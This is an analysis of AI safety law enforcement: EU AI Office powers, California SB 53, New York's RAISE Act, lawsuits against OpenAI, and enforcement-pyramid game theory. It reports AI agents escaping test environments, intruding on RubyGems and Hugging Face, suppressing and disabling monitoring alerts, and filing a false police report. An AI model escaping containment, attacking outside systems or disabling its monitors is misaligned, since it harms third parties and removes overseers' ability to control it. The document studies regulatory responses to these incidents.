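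The year without fines resembled the trial period that supporters of voluntary codes recommend, except that the duties were already law and companies knew when fines would begin. A company that failed to prepare during that year could not later argue that the rules had surprised it.

Developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm WSGR. Since developers replace their leading models every few months, the extra time mostly helps older products.

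Since August 2026, the AI Office has had a sequence of powers, which Christoph sets out article by article.

| Power | What can the AI Office or Commission do? | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Requests to more than 30 companies, then further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code | None announced |
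| Article 93 | Require a company to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Article 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has isn't enough, or when the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, formally warns it of a systemic risk. The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the company before demanding access or corrective measures. If the company offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding on that company and close the matter without finding that it broke the law.

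The €15 million and 3% ceilings on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, €15 million is higher, so a startup with a turnover of €50 million could in theory owe 30% of it. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the 3% ceiling at more than €9 billion. Withdrawing a leading model from the European market might cost a large developer more than most fines would, and it is the only one of these measures that could stop a dangerous product from reaching customers.

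### The first requests, August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that more than 30 companies had received requests, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), but it did not name them.

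The document was titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler didn't think it was that simple. A Commission spokesman told AFP that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, lists three subjects: how companies protect their models against security threats, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models after release. By sending similar questions to so many companies at once instead of waiting for a scandal, the Office can compare the answers and see which companies are behind.

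In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. OpenAI had signed the code, whose deadlines for reporting incidents are measured in days, but Soares writes that the company never submitted the report that the Act required. In September, the Commission acknowledged an apparent breach of the reporting rules.

The Commission then sent separate questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, the news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October. Virkkunen discussed the requests publicly at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had judged the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient. The requests are a fairly clear example of what a legal power adds to voluntary disclosure. American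 readers who found OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack incomplete could only complain or wait for a prosecutor, but the AI Office could demand the missing facts, and a company that withholds them or supplies misleading ones can be fined.

The Commission asked more questions in November, according to reporting by Maximilian Henning of Rapporteur, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, a weakness in the safeguards themselves that extends beyond the summer's events.

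None of this was yet an investigation in the legal sense, although press reports have sometimes called it one. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's answer that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

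Any fine will probably take a long time. In July 2026 the Commission adopted procedural rules that cover how it opens and closes investigations, how companies can see the file and defend themselves, and how long it has to impose a fine, according to Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova (2026), in *European Legal Update*. Under the EU's earlier law on online platforms, duties began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months and fined it in December 2025. At the same speed, the first fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would come around the end of 2028.

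In July 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million under the platform law for failing to adequately assess and reduce the risk of illegal goods on its site. According to Patašiūtė and colleagues, the Commission found that the company had underestimated the resources it needed and used poor measures of its own success. Article 55 imposes a similar duty, so an AI developer can't assume that a weak risk assessment will be enough.

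### Does the Act reach a model that is still being tested?

The incidents that prompted the October requests happened during internal tests, but the AI Act mainly regulates products that companies put on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to two exclusions. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Article 2(8) puts such activity outside the Act's scope. OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face mainly to a model that it used only for internal research. If the exclusions mean what they appear to, Article 55 may never have applied to this model.

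The Commission reads the law differently, and told Soares that developers' duties to assess and mitigate risk, including loss of control, apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The duty to notify the Commission partly supports this reading, because it arises when a company knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before release. Signatories of the code have also agreed to choose points during development at which they will run lighter tests. An assessment that starts only on release day would be too late to catch a model that can escape its test environment.

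Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market", which makes it awkward to apply to a model that was never a product but still reached real systems. The Act's research exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. But the Act defines those tests as trials of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI's model was presumably not intended to break into another company's computers.

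The Commission may be able to act without fully winning this argument. According to Bloomberg's sources, it could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Its case would be stronger if it could tie that failure to a model the company later released, because the exclusions cover only what happens before a model reaches the market. A risk assessment of the released model would be poor if it ignored an escape by an earlier version. For a model that a company never intends to sell, the Commission would have to defend its broader reading.

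A company could also argue that a fine over the episodes at RubyGems in May or Hugging Face in July would be retroactive. The duties already applied then, but the Commission couldn't impose fines until 2 August 2026. The Commission could avoid this argument by focusing on what the company failed to do after that date, such as correcting a risk assessment that the summer's events had shown to be wrong. Its November questions about how both companies had changed their practices would be useful in such a case.

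Even if the regulator won, it might not have a suitable remedy. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin regards market restriction as one of the Act's strongest tools, but told Soares that a company can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Market restriction also does little about a model that was never on sale. Pandit suggests that the regulator clarify what safeguards it could require, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

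Asked in September about proposals to slow AI development, the Commission insisted that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the powers exist but wants clearer rules for research and more support for the AI Office. If Gori's doubts are justified, a court could leave the Commission with strong powers over finished products but much weaker ones over the stage where the most serious incidents so far have occurred.

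### Relying on what developers report

Most of what the AI Office knows about a model comes from the company that built it. The developer calculates how much computing power it used, notifies the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, assesses the risks, and decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. OpenAI's missing report on RubyGems illustrates the weakness of relying on the developer. A reporting deadline has no effect if the company never files and the regulator has no other way to learn of the incident.

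Three campaigning organizations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this in an open letter to EU leaders in November. Their main complaint, according to Uuk's summary, is that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers themselves declare. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary.

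A maximum fine deters less when discovery is unlikely. If the hypothetical developer's safeguard again costs $120 million and the maximum fine is $300 million, an even chance of discovery makes the expected fine $150 million, which is enough to make the company comply even if its reputation doesn't suffer. With a one in ten chance, the expected fine is only $30 million, and the company would comply only if discovery would also do at least $900 million of damage to its reputation.

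The AI Office can punish developers for false answers, and in August it opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with developers and another for businesses that build on their models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A direct evaluation under Article 92 would be a stronger check, because the Office could run its own tests and compare the results with the developer's. Until it has done this at least once, companies can only guess how carefully it will examine what they submit.

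### A small office with a growing job

The unit that oversees the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each company that received a request in August. By comparison, the American nuclear industry's institute sent about 20 people to inspect a single site. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, one of the organizations behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain is an advocacy group, but Christoph also considers the Office significantly short of resources.

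The Office's workload has grown. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 made it solely responsible for supervising AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which could include a developer's own chatbot as well as the model inside it. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes this as a central element of the change. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but the same sentence of the Act leaves the normal budget process unchanged, so the Office still has to compete with the rest of the Commission for money.

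Outside experts can make up part of the shortfall. The Office can appoint them to evaluate a model, and the Scientific Panel and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advise it. But Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Several of the best known, including METR and Apollo Research, already work inside OpenAI or Anthropic on terms those companies agreed to, so the Office may have to choose between evaluators who know the models well and those who don't depend on the developers for access.

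## Can American law hold developers to the safety plans they write?

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office, so developers' safety plans have become legally binding mainly through state law. Since 1 January 2026, California's Attorney General has been able to seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. By early December, he had announced no case under that power, and his November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on older laws that apply to every business.

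### What California's law requires

According to the California Legislature's digest, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large developer to "write, implement" and publish a framework. A developer that ignores its framework breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt.

National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) lists some of what a framework must cover, including how the company assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and governs its own use of its models. The company must review the framework at least once a year. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services non-public summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

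Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around the company's controls can count only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer may therefore not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's servers and steals data.

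SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. A company has a defense if its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith. Employees who win a retaliation case can recover their legal fees, which matters because few people can afford to sue a frontier developer. From 2027, the state will publish annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, but these will be anonymized, so customers and investors won't learn from them which company had the problem.

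SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the first penalty could have reached $50 million. The vetoed bill would also have required developers to undergo annual independent audits and to be able to shut a model down completely.

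The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) contains no general duty to be careful, so a developer that faithfully follows a poor plan can still comply. The Legislature acknowledges in the bill's findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but findings explain a law's purpose and don't create obligations.

### Why a vague plan is safer for the company

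Suppose two developers each release a model that completes 55% of a set of cyberattack tasks, with the same weak, unfinished safeguards. The first developer promised in its framework not to release a model that completes more than 40% of those tasks until two named safeguards are working. The second promised to "evaluate cyber capabilities and apply proportionate mitigations".

The first developer has broken its framework, and a prosecutor could prove it with two documents and a test result. To win a case against the second, the prosecutor would need experts to testify that the safeguards were disproportionate, and the company would hire its own experts to disagree. The developer that drafted its framework more carefully therefore faces the greater legal risk.

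A company has 30 days to publish a revised plan, so it might also release a model under new rules that the public hasn't yet seen. A prosecutor would want to verify when the company made the change, which is another reason to give outside checkers access to dated records.

A company can be only so vague in its safety plan. It has to address every subject on the legislature's list, and an empty answer could fail to comply. European regulators may demand more detail, and staff and customers may notice if a new version says less than the old one. But none of these limits gives California's Attorney General a clear standard to enforce.

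The penalty does little to change a developer's incentive to comply. In the earlier example of a $120 million safeguard and an even chance of discovery, a single $1 million penalty lowers the reputational loss needed to make compliance worthwhile from $240 million to $239 million. SB 53 probably has more effect through the publicity a prosecution would bring and by giving the company's own lawyers a reason to ask whether the company has followed its plan.

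### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", even if the developer's own safety plan allowed it. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The amended act drops the ban and reduces the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so New York could not yet enforce it in early December 2026.

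New York's law kept some advantages over California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and can write more detailed rules. That office could eventually specify what an adequate framework contains, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions.

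The hypothetical developer with the late, incomplete report and the premature release would face a penalty of at most $3 million in California. In New York, the maximum would be $7 million, or 0.07% of its annual revenue, if a court treated the three failures as successive violations.

### The Midas Project's two complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Both disputes depend on what OpenAI promised in its own documents.

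| Release | What does OpenAI's framework promise? | What does the Midas Project say is missing? | What does OpenAI reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk | The safeguards against a misaligned model | They apply only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026 | An assessment of each new model in four risk categories, with a tier from one to three in each | Any published tier, and any assessment of loss of control | It is confident that it complies, and its older framework remains the foundation of its approach |

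Sam Altman said that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At this level, the framework requires extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before release.

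OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It concluded from tests and staff judgment that the model lacked this ability. But OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project objects that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

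Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. If a court did, it would have to decide whether the ambiguity helps or hurts OpenAI. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but an unclear penalty in favor of the defendant. A safety framework under SB 53 resembles both, because the company writes the terms and the state imposes the penalty.

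The timing of the explanation is also a problem for OpenAI. OpenAI had nothing to revise if the safety report only clarified what the framework had always meant, but adding a condition could be a material change that required a revised framework. A framework does little to bind a developer in practice if the developer can decide on release day what it means.

In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. It covers four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tier for any of the four.

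OpenAI did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework and gave Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". OpenAI says the newer document explains how its safety practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control. Results under that framework therefore can't show that OpenAI carried out the missing assessment of loss of control, the type of failure behind the summer's incidents.

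OpenAI might argue that it promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them. But SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report on each new model, so OpenAI's summaries look incomplete if it did assign the tiers. If it didn't, it seems to have ignored its own framework. OpenAI could still have a defense if the framework allows it more discretion than the quoted parts suggest, or if a tier concerned risks too small to count as catastrophic.

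The second complaint seems stronger than the first because it depends less on interpretation. When a developer promises a number from one to three, it is easy to see that the number is missing. OpenAI could have avoided the complaint by promising only to "consider" loss of control. The possible penalty is also small. OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier.

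Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 sets a low minimum: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His organization can't sue OpenAI under the law. After the first complaint, the Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### California's case against OpenAI

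California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena for evidence at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) added that the state was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court.

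California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about dangerous tests and obstructed the state's investigation. The California Department of Justice complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", a small amount of other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

The state does not base its case on SB 53. The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law (section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code) and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so a prosecutor can use it to enforce other statutes. But *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists the violations the state alleges, and none is a violation of SB 53.

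One of the state's allegations, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, does resemble an SB 53 case. The failure would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework. Under SB 53, the state would have to connect the failure to the framework, and perhaps to catastrophic risk, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law it can rely on anything OpenAI told the public.

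OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Pusateri cited the company's detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behavior. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had notified the affected organizations and worked constructively with the Attorney General's office.

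Other developers did disclose similar incidents, so the first part of this reply is a fair comment on whom the state chose to sue. It isn't much of a legal defense, since a misleading statement is still misleading if a competitor had the same problem. The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. That dispute should be easier to resolve, because a judge can compare the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over and order it to produce more.

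### Why older laws can reach further

An AI disclosure law specifies what a company must publish and when, while a law against deception applies to anything the company says, whether in a system card, a blog post or an interview. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the Attorney General must show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that a particular customer relied on the statement. That law also has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

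Suppose a developer tells customers that it tests its models in a sealed environment, but its staff know that the environment has leaked twice without hurting anyone. SB 53 probably doesn't require an incident report, and the statement breaks SB 53 only if it concerns catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's framework. The state could make a simpler argument under the Unfair Competition Law, that the company said "sealed" when it knew otherwise.

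A company could face a public nuisance claim even if it had never made a statement about safety. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms health or interferes with the use of property and affects a considerable number of people. According to Vinyas, California argues that intrusions by OpenAI's agents obstructed the free use of property and that the company's testing practices put anyone with an internet-connected device at risk.

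Judges have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld much of a ruling against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the lower court had applied nuisance law too broadly. OpenAI could argue that a few intrusions into particular computer systems didn't affect the general public, and that the risk of future attacks is too uncertain to count. California will have to persuade the court that OpenAI's testing is an ongoing danger.

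| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the state prove? | A breach of a listed duty or of the company's own framework | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice | Harm or interference that affects a considerable number of people |
| Does the company's plan matter? | It sets much of the standard | It can be evidence of a promise | It can be evidence of what the company knew |
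| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation | No set penalty; the company may have to pay to fix the problem |
| Can a court order the company to change what it does? | SB 53 itself provides only for a penalty | Yes | Yes |

The Unfair Competition Law's maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation is far less than $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the maximum for one defendant would be $2.5 billion. Courts have some freedom to decide what is reasonable. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

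Court orders may matter more than money. A judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, including in the experiments that caused the incidents, and to give up profits from unlawful practices. But a final judgment can take years. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas on LessWrong, doubted that the case would have any effect in time unless the state asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continues.

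Deception law alone gives developers a reason to say nothing, but SB 53 partly offsets this by requiring large developers to publish something. Prosecutors can then compare those statements with what the company did, and deception law provides stronger remedies than SB 53 if the statements are misleading. Neither law stops a company from making its required statements as bland as possible.

### Other states, campaigners and the Federal Trade Commission

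Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* accuses them of putting speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety and falsely assuring people that ChatGPT was safe. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is making ten claims, including negligence, misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

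Eight more states sued on 14 October. Vinyas notes that most of the other states use the rogue-agent incidents mainly to argue that OpenAI deceived ChatGPT's customers, while California treats the owners of the attacked systems and the general public as the victims. Some states want more specific orders than California does, including orders to disclose incidents and to stop developing or evaluating new models until third parties have verified the safeguards.

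Private groups have asked for even more. On 12 November, the consumer organization Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the Unfair Competition Law. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) says they aim to halt further development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

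Much of the groups' evidence comes from the companies' own statements. The groups quote Altman calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and Anthropic telling prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Supporters of disclosure may not welcome this use of it, because if courts treat a frank warning as an admission that a product is unlawfully dangerous, company lawyers will advise against giving one.

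The groups face obstacles that the Attorney General does not. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted that an organization can sometimes meet this test by spending staff time responding to the practice, so the groups may be able to sue. But they can't collect civil penalties, and persuading a judge to freeze frontier development at five companies will be much harder than proving that one statement was misleading.

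The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could enforce similar rules nationally, because federal law forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In July 2023, The Washington Post reported that the agency had sent OpenAI a 20-page demand for records as part of an investigation into whether the company had harmed people through false statements about them or poor data security. Such inquiries are normally confidential and can end without charges, so other developers can learn little about the FTC's expectations from news of one. A settlement could do more, since it often requires a company to keep specific promises for years under threat of further penalties.

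### OpenAI asks for a tougher law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed before it passed. The request came a month after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

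The proposal would close a gap, because the attack had not triggered California's disclosure rules. It would also bind OpenAI's rivals, which would help OpenAI because it has already had to pay for better monitoring. But OpenAI proposed limiting the new duty to conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and compromise the outsider's confidential information. In their complaint, Public Citizen and the other groups mention an AI agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The proposed definition would probably not cover this, because an agent can submit a false report without breaking into anything.

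OpenAI's definition might also miss problems that stay inside the company. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is alarming even if no outsider's data leaks. SB 53's existing category for deceptive models might cover this behavior, but only if the agents deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk.

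The request came ten days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August, and no known amendment resulted. A new session begins on 7 December. By then OpenAI will be defending itself in court against the state, which may complicate the company's role as an adviser on the law.

### Could federal law override the states?

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

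A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force needs a legal ground that a judge will accept. One argument is that a state unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce when it regulates companies that operate nationwide. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs.

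Supporters of pre-emption can point to duplication between state laws. From January 2027, a developer could have to report the same incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, and more states may add their own rules. Developers with thousands of customers in every state would find it easier to follow one national standard. California's SB 53 already allows the state to let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

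The main objection to pre-emption is that no binding federal standard existed in early December 2026, although members of Congress had proposed several. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, the White House accord, which has no sanctions, would be the main federal text on frontier safety. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The most defensible version of pre-emption would therefore set a national standard at least as demanding as the state laws it replaced, but some companies support pre-emption because they hope for a weaker one.

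The fate of cases like California's would also depend on the wording. A federal law that cancelled state rules aimed specifically at AI could end SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave ordinary consumer-protection and nuisance law intact. States could still sue over misleading safety claims, but they could no longer require companies to publish the plans and reports in which many of those claims appear.

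Disclosure laws also face a constitutional challenge that doesn't depend on Congress. xAI has sued to block a different California law, which requires developers to summarize their training data. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and forces it to speak in violation of the First, as Sokhansanj explains in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. A district court refused to block the law, and xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Open Markets Institute has urged that court to uphold the decision.

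SB 53 is probably easier to defend on trade secrets, since companies may redact them. The free-speech argument could be harder to answer. A company that must state its model's release date is disclosing a plain fact, but it could argue that explaining how it judges catastrophic risk means expressing an opinion on a disputed subject. If the Ninth Circuit accepted a broad version of xAI's argument, developers could use it to challenge the duty to publish a safety framework, and prosecutors would have to rely on what companies still chose to say.

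## How could enforcement escalate, and what should trigger each step?

In an enforcement pyramid, a regulator begins with persuasion and moves to harsher sanctions when a company doesn't cooperate. It needs a range of sanctions because small fines alone would do little against a dangerous model, and a regulator that can only ban products will hesitate to do so over a late document. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give a federal regulator some of the harsher sanctions for frontier AI.

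### The pyramid and the game behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the enforcement pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their main example, the regulator handles most cases through persuasion, which forms the pyramid's wide base. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the company's license. When the company starts cooperating again, the regulator moves back down.

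Persuasion takes few resources, and early punishment can turn a willing company into a resentful one that does the minimum. But persuasion works on an unwilling company only if both sides know that the regulator could impose a much harsher penalty. Regulators also need intermediate sanctions, because if they can only revoke a license, companies can safely assume that they won't do so for an ordinary breach.

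Ayres and Braithwaite also favored "enforced self-regulation", in which a company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them, and the state punishes breaches. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to write their own rules and punishes breaches, but it doesn't require a regulator to approve the rules, so developers can safely write vague ones.

The pyramid builds on a model in the political scientist John Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), which treats regulation as a repeated game between a company and a regulator. In each round the company complies or cheats, and the regulator is flexible or strict. Suppose the company earns R = 3 when both cooperate, T = 5 when it cheats a flexible regulator without being detected in that round, and P = 1 when the two are in open conflict. The regulator starts flexible and turns strict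 permanently once it discovers cheating.

Let w be the weight the company puts on the next round compared with this one, from 0 to 1. Honest behavior is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). The company therefore cooperates when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A patient company with w = 0.8 earns 15 by cooperating and 9 by cheating. An impatient one with w = 0.3 earns about 4.3 by cooperating and 5.4 by cheating, so it cheats.

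Slow detection makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the regulator needs two rounds to discover the cheating, the company receives the payoff of 5 twice, and w must be at least 0.71. Quick forgiveness has a similar effect. If the regulator is strict for only one round, the company gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 in the next round, so it benefits from cheating if it values the future even slightly less than the present. With two strict rounds, w must be at least about 0.62. A regulator can forgive, but it has to stay strict long enough for the company to lose more than it gained from the breach.

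### When one breach is too many

The weight on the future, w, includes the chance that there will be another round on the same terms. A developer may expect to win the race to build far more capable AI and become too rich or important to punish. If it thinks there is a 60% chance of this before the next round, w can't exceed 0.4, which is too low to keep it from cheating. The prize can also raise the payoff from cheating. If that payoff is 20 instead of 5 because cheating captures a market, the developer needs a w of about 0.89 to stay honest.

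Irreversible harm causes a different problem, because the company's payoffs don't include harm to others. A regulator that starts flexible learns which companies are untrustworthy by letting each of them cheat once. Suppose five developers each cheat once, and each breach carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 4.9%, and the regulator can't undo a catastrophe by being strict in the next round.

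Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that when a risk is catastrophic, climbing the enforcement pyramid one level at a time may be inappropriate, and the regulator may have to go directly to a higher level. They had other doubts that apply to AI. Some companies break rules because they can't comply, so a harsher sanction doesn't help. Anthropic, for example, said it might be unable to reach its highest security levels without help from the national security community. Companies may also care more about competitors and investors than about the regulator. Once a regulator has punished a company, the two may find it hard to return to persuasion.

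Baldwin and Black also wanted regulators to put as much thought into detecting breaches and reviewing their own methods as into punishing companies, since an enforcement pyramid has no effect on breaches that nobody finds.

A frontier AI developer's misconduct should bring gradually harsher treatment, but a dangerous model should be restricted immediately, even if its developer has cooperated fully.

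### How large must a fine be?

For example, a developer with an annual turnover of $30 billion might save $50 million by skipping a safeguard. Under the incentive condition explained earlier, a fine deters this even without reputational damage if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is at least $50 million.

| Maximum fine | Chance of a penalty needed to deter the company |
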